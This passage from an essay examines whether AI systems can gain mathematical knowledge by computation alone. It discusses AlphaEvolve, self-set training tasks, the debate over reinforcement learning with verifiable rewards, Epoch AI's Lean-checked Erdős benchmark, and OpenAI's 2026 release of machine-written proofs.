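AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, while applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Anyone can confirm the result by algebra, so the check added no information about the world. DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

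Other scores came from measurement. AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, cutting training time by about 1 percent. How fast code runs depends on the chip, so each timing added a little information about the hardware. Gemini models had proposed the changes, so this was also a small case of a system improving the process that produces its successors. But a 1 percent reduction doesn't compound into much, and people chose what to optimise.

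Unlike AlphaZero, the language models in AlphaEvolve were trained on a large part of what people have written about programming and mathematics. Some apparent discoveries may be techniques from obscure papers applied in a new setting. The record of 48 can't have been in the training data if nobody had found it, but the methods that led to it could have been.

### Tasks that a model sets itself

AlphaEvolve's users still chose the problems, but in *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues let the model choose its own. The model writes a short program with an input, then tries to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to determine which answers are correct. Training rewards the model for solving tasks and for proposing ones that it solves only some of the time. The average score of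 a model with seven billion weights on coding and mathematics tests rose from about 40 to 50 percent, with no tasks or answers from people after its initial training on human text.

*R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, uses no interpreter. One copy of a model sets mathematics questions, another answers each of them many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Scores on outside tests also rose. An interpreter doesn't accept wrong answers as correct, however hard the task, but this method did so more often as the questions got harder. The share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 percent over three rounds.

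These experiments show that a language model can get better at tests without new tasks from people. Both systems started with models already trained on far more mathematics and code than any person has read, so the experiments don't show how much a model could learn from nothing. A network with random weights would almost never write a valid program, so the interpreter would have almost nothing to reward.

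### Adding abilities or making them easier to use

Much recent progress in language models' reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this adds abilities or only makes existing ones easier to elicit.

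They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on several mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one comparison at 128 attempts, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points.

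For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of its attempts. After training, it solves one in 80 percent of attempts and never solves the other. Its average score with one attempt rises from 5 to 40 percent. But with 100 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems (a 99.4 percent chance for each), while the trained model would solve only one.

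*The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly concludes that current RLVR mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve instead of expanding it. It adds that RLVR is unlikely to produce advanced reasoning in some models, such as the early GPT-2. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also cites evidence that the training mainly activates or rearranges what a model already has.

The best reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME, a widely used American math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses include the right answer about 12 percent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that RLVR helps at every k. This correction is fair, but it requires judging the reasoning, which is harder to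 do reliably than comparing two numbers.

Other researchers report that training can give a model new abilities. In the ProRL project, researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. They reported that its average score with a single attempt rose by about 15 percent in mathematics and 55 percent on logic puzzles. The trained model also solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Whether training adds new abilities may therefore depend on how long it lasts and how much the base model had already practised the subject.

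*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary RLVR tends to stop at the base model's limits. If every attempt at a problem fails, none earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. A verdict carries one bit if the model solves the problem half the time, about 0.08 bits if it solves it 1 percent of the time, and none if failure is certain. The curriculum is therefore meant to lead a model towards problems that give it no signal at first.

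The dispute matters less than it seems for the claim about closed programs. A language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts any model would eventually solve any problem that has an answer. Saying that a model "can solve" a problem is therefore meaningful only with a limit on attempts. If a base model needs 200 attempts and a trained one needs two, they have different abilities under a limit of ten, even if the training only shifted probabilities. Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction fails because of the same ambiguity.

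The source of the verdicts also matters. Many RLVR data sets contain answers that people worked out, so each verdict gives the model some information about a human answer. When an interpreter or proof checker produces the verdict instead, the whole loop can in principle run on a sealed computer.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics is a good place to look for gains in knowledge without observation, because a proof needs no measurements. But the answer must not already be in the training data. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that were unknown to Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main list of Erdős problems.

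Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a much better test. Bloom chose 68 problems that were important, difficult and unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so that a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model gets Lean and its library of existing mathematics, other mathematical software, and an offline collection of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier. It has no network access. A separate checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the right statement from permitted axioms. The system is therefore practically closed once an attempt begins. Apart from the random numbers it draws, it computes everything it learns.

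GPT-6 Astra, in a version that OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved three more problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
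| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Together, these attempts cost over $220,000, and 172 attempts at the remaining problems produced nothing. The score was low partly because the proofs had to be written in Lean. An OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture earlier in 2026 with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

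Astra added almost no information, as algorithmic information theory measures it. A short program can generate every possible Lean proof in order of length and stop at the first one that settles problem 74, so some disproof has only slightly more complexity than the statement and the checker together. That search would take longer than the universe will last. In the benchmark run, Astra took 15 hours to find an answer that nobody had known and that anyone with a copy of Lean could then confirm.

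This is probably the best evidence so far that computing alone can produce new mathematics, but it is evidence only about the run. Astra started with what it had learned from human text and a library that took people years to write, so its success doesn't show that a program without these could have made progress. Its failure on the other 63 problems doesn't support the information argument either, because their solutions may be just as simple in terms of K. Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

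### The 722 manuscripts

That release came on 6 October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes 722 papers on 372 problems, all from an unreleased OpenAI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems. If the 372 problems are among those 4,000, the model made progress on roughly 9 percent. Most results followed one fixed procedure and took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

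A day later OpenAI withdrew three papers because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that the company revised 14 more and that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, so readers have to rely on the written proofs for the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the papers to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

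It is harder to say what this model received from outside than it was for Epoch's test. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland regards such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, two mathematicians working on it alleged that the company had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied.

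Both doubts concern how much of a proof the model worked out, not whether the proof is correct. A proof that combines three human ideas in a new way is still a gain from computing, but a smaller one than a proof worked out from the axioms.

### What the checker can't settle

Lean's proof check is about as reliable as any check in science, but it shows only that the formal statement has been proved. A mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

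Both difficulties have come up. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports a study by Anders Hansen's group at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the proof in the accompanying paper. But Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

On 26 October OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical post on a Columbia University website, argues that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. If so, the checker correctly verified a proof that does not solve the prize problem. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says that the physicists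 assessing the material have mostly checked that the Lean code agrees with the written claims, and that their assessments of the other parts are highly incomplete.

A correct proof can also teach its readers very little. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians who believe the Navier–Stokes paper is right say they have learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. They have learned more than the "nothing" of the headline, since they now have good reason to believe something that nobody could establish before. But they had hoped for methods that would help with the next problem, and somebody still has to work through the paper's 166 pages to get those.
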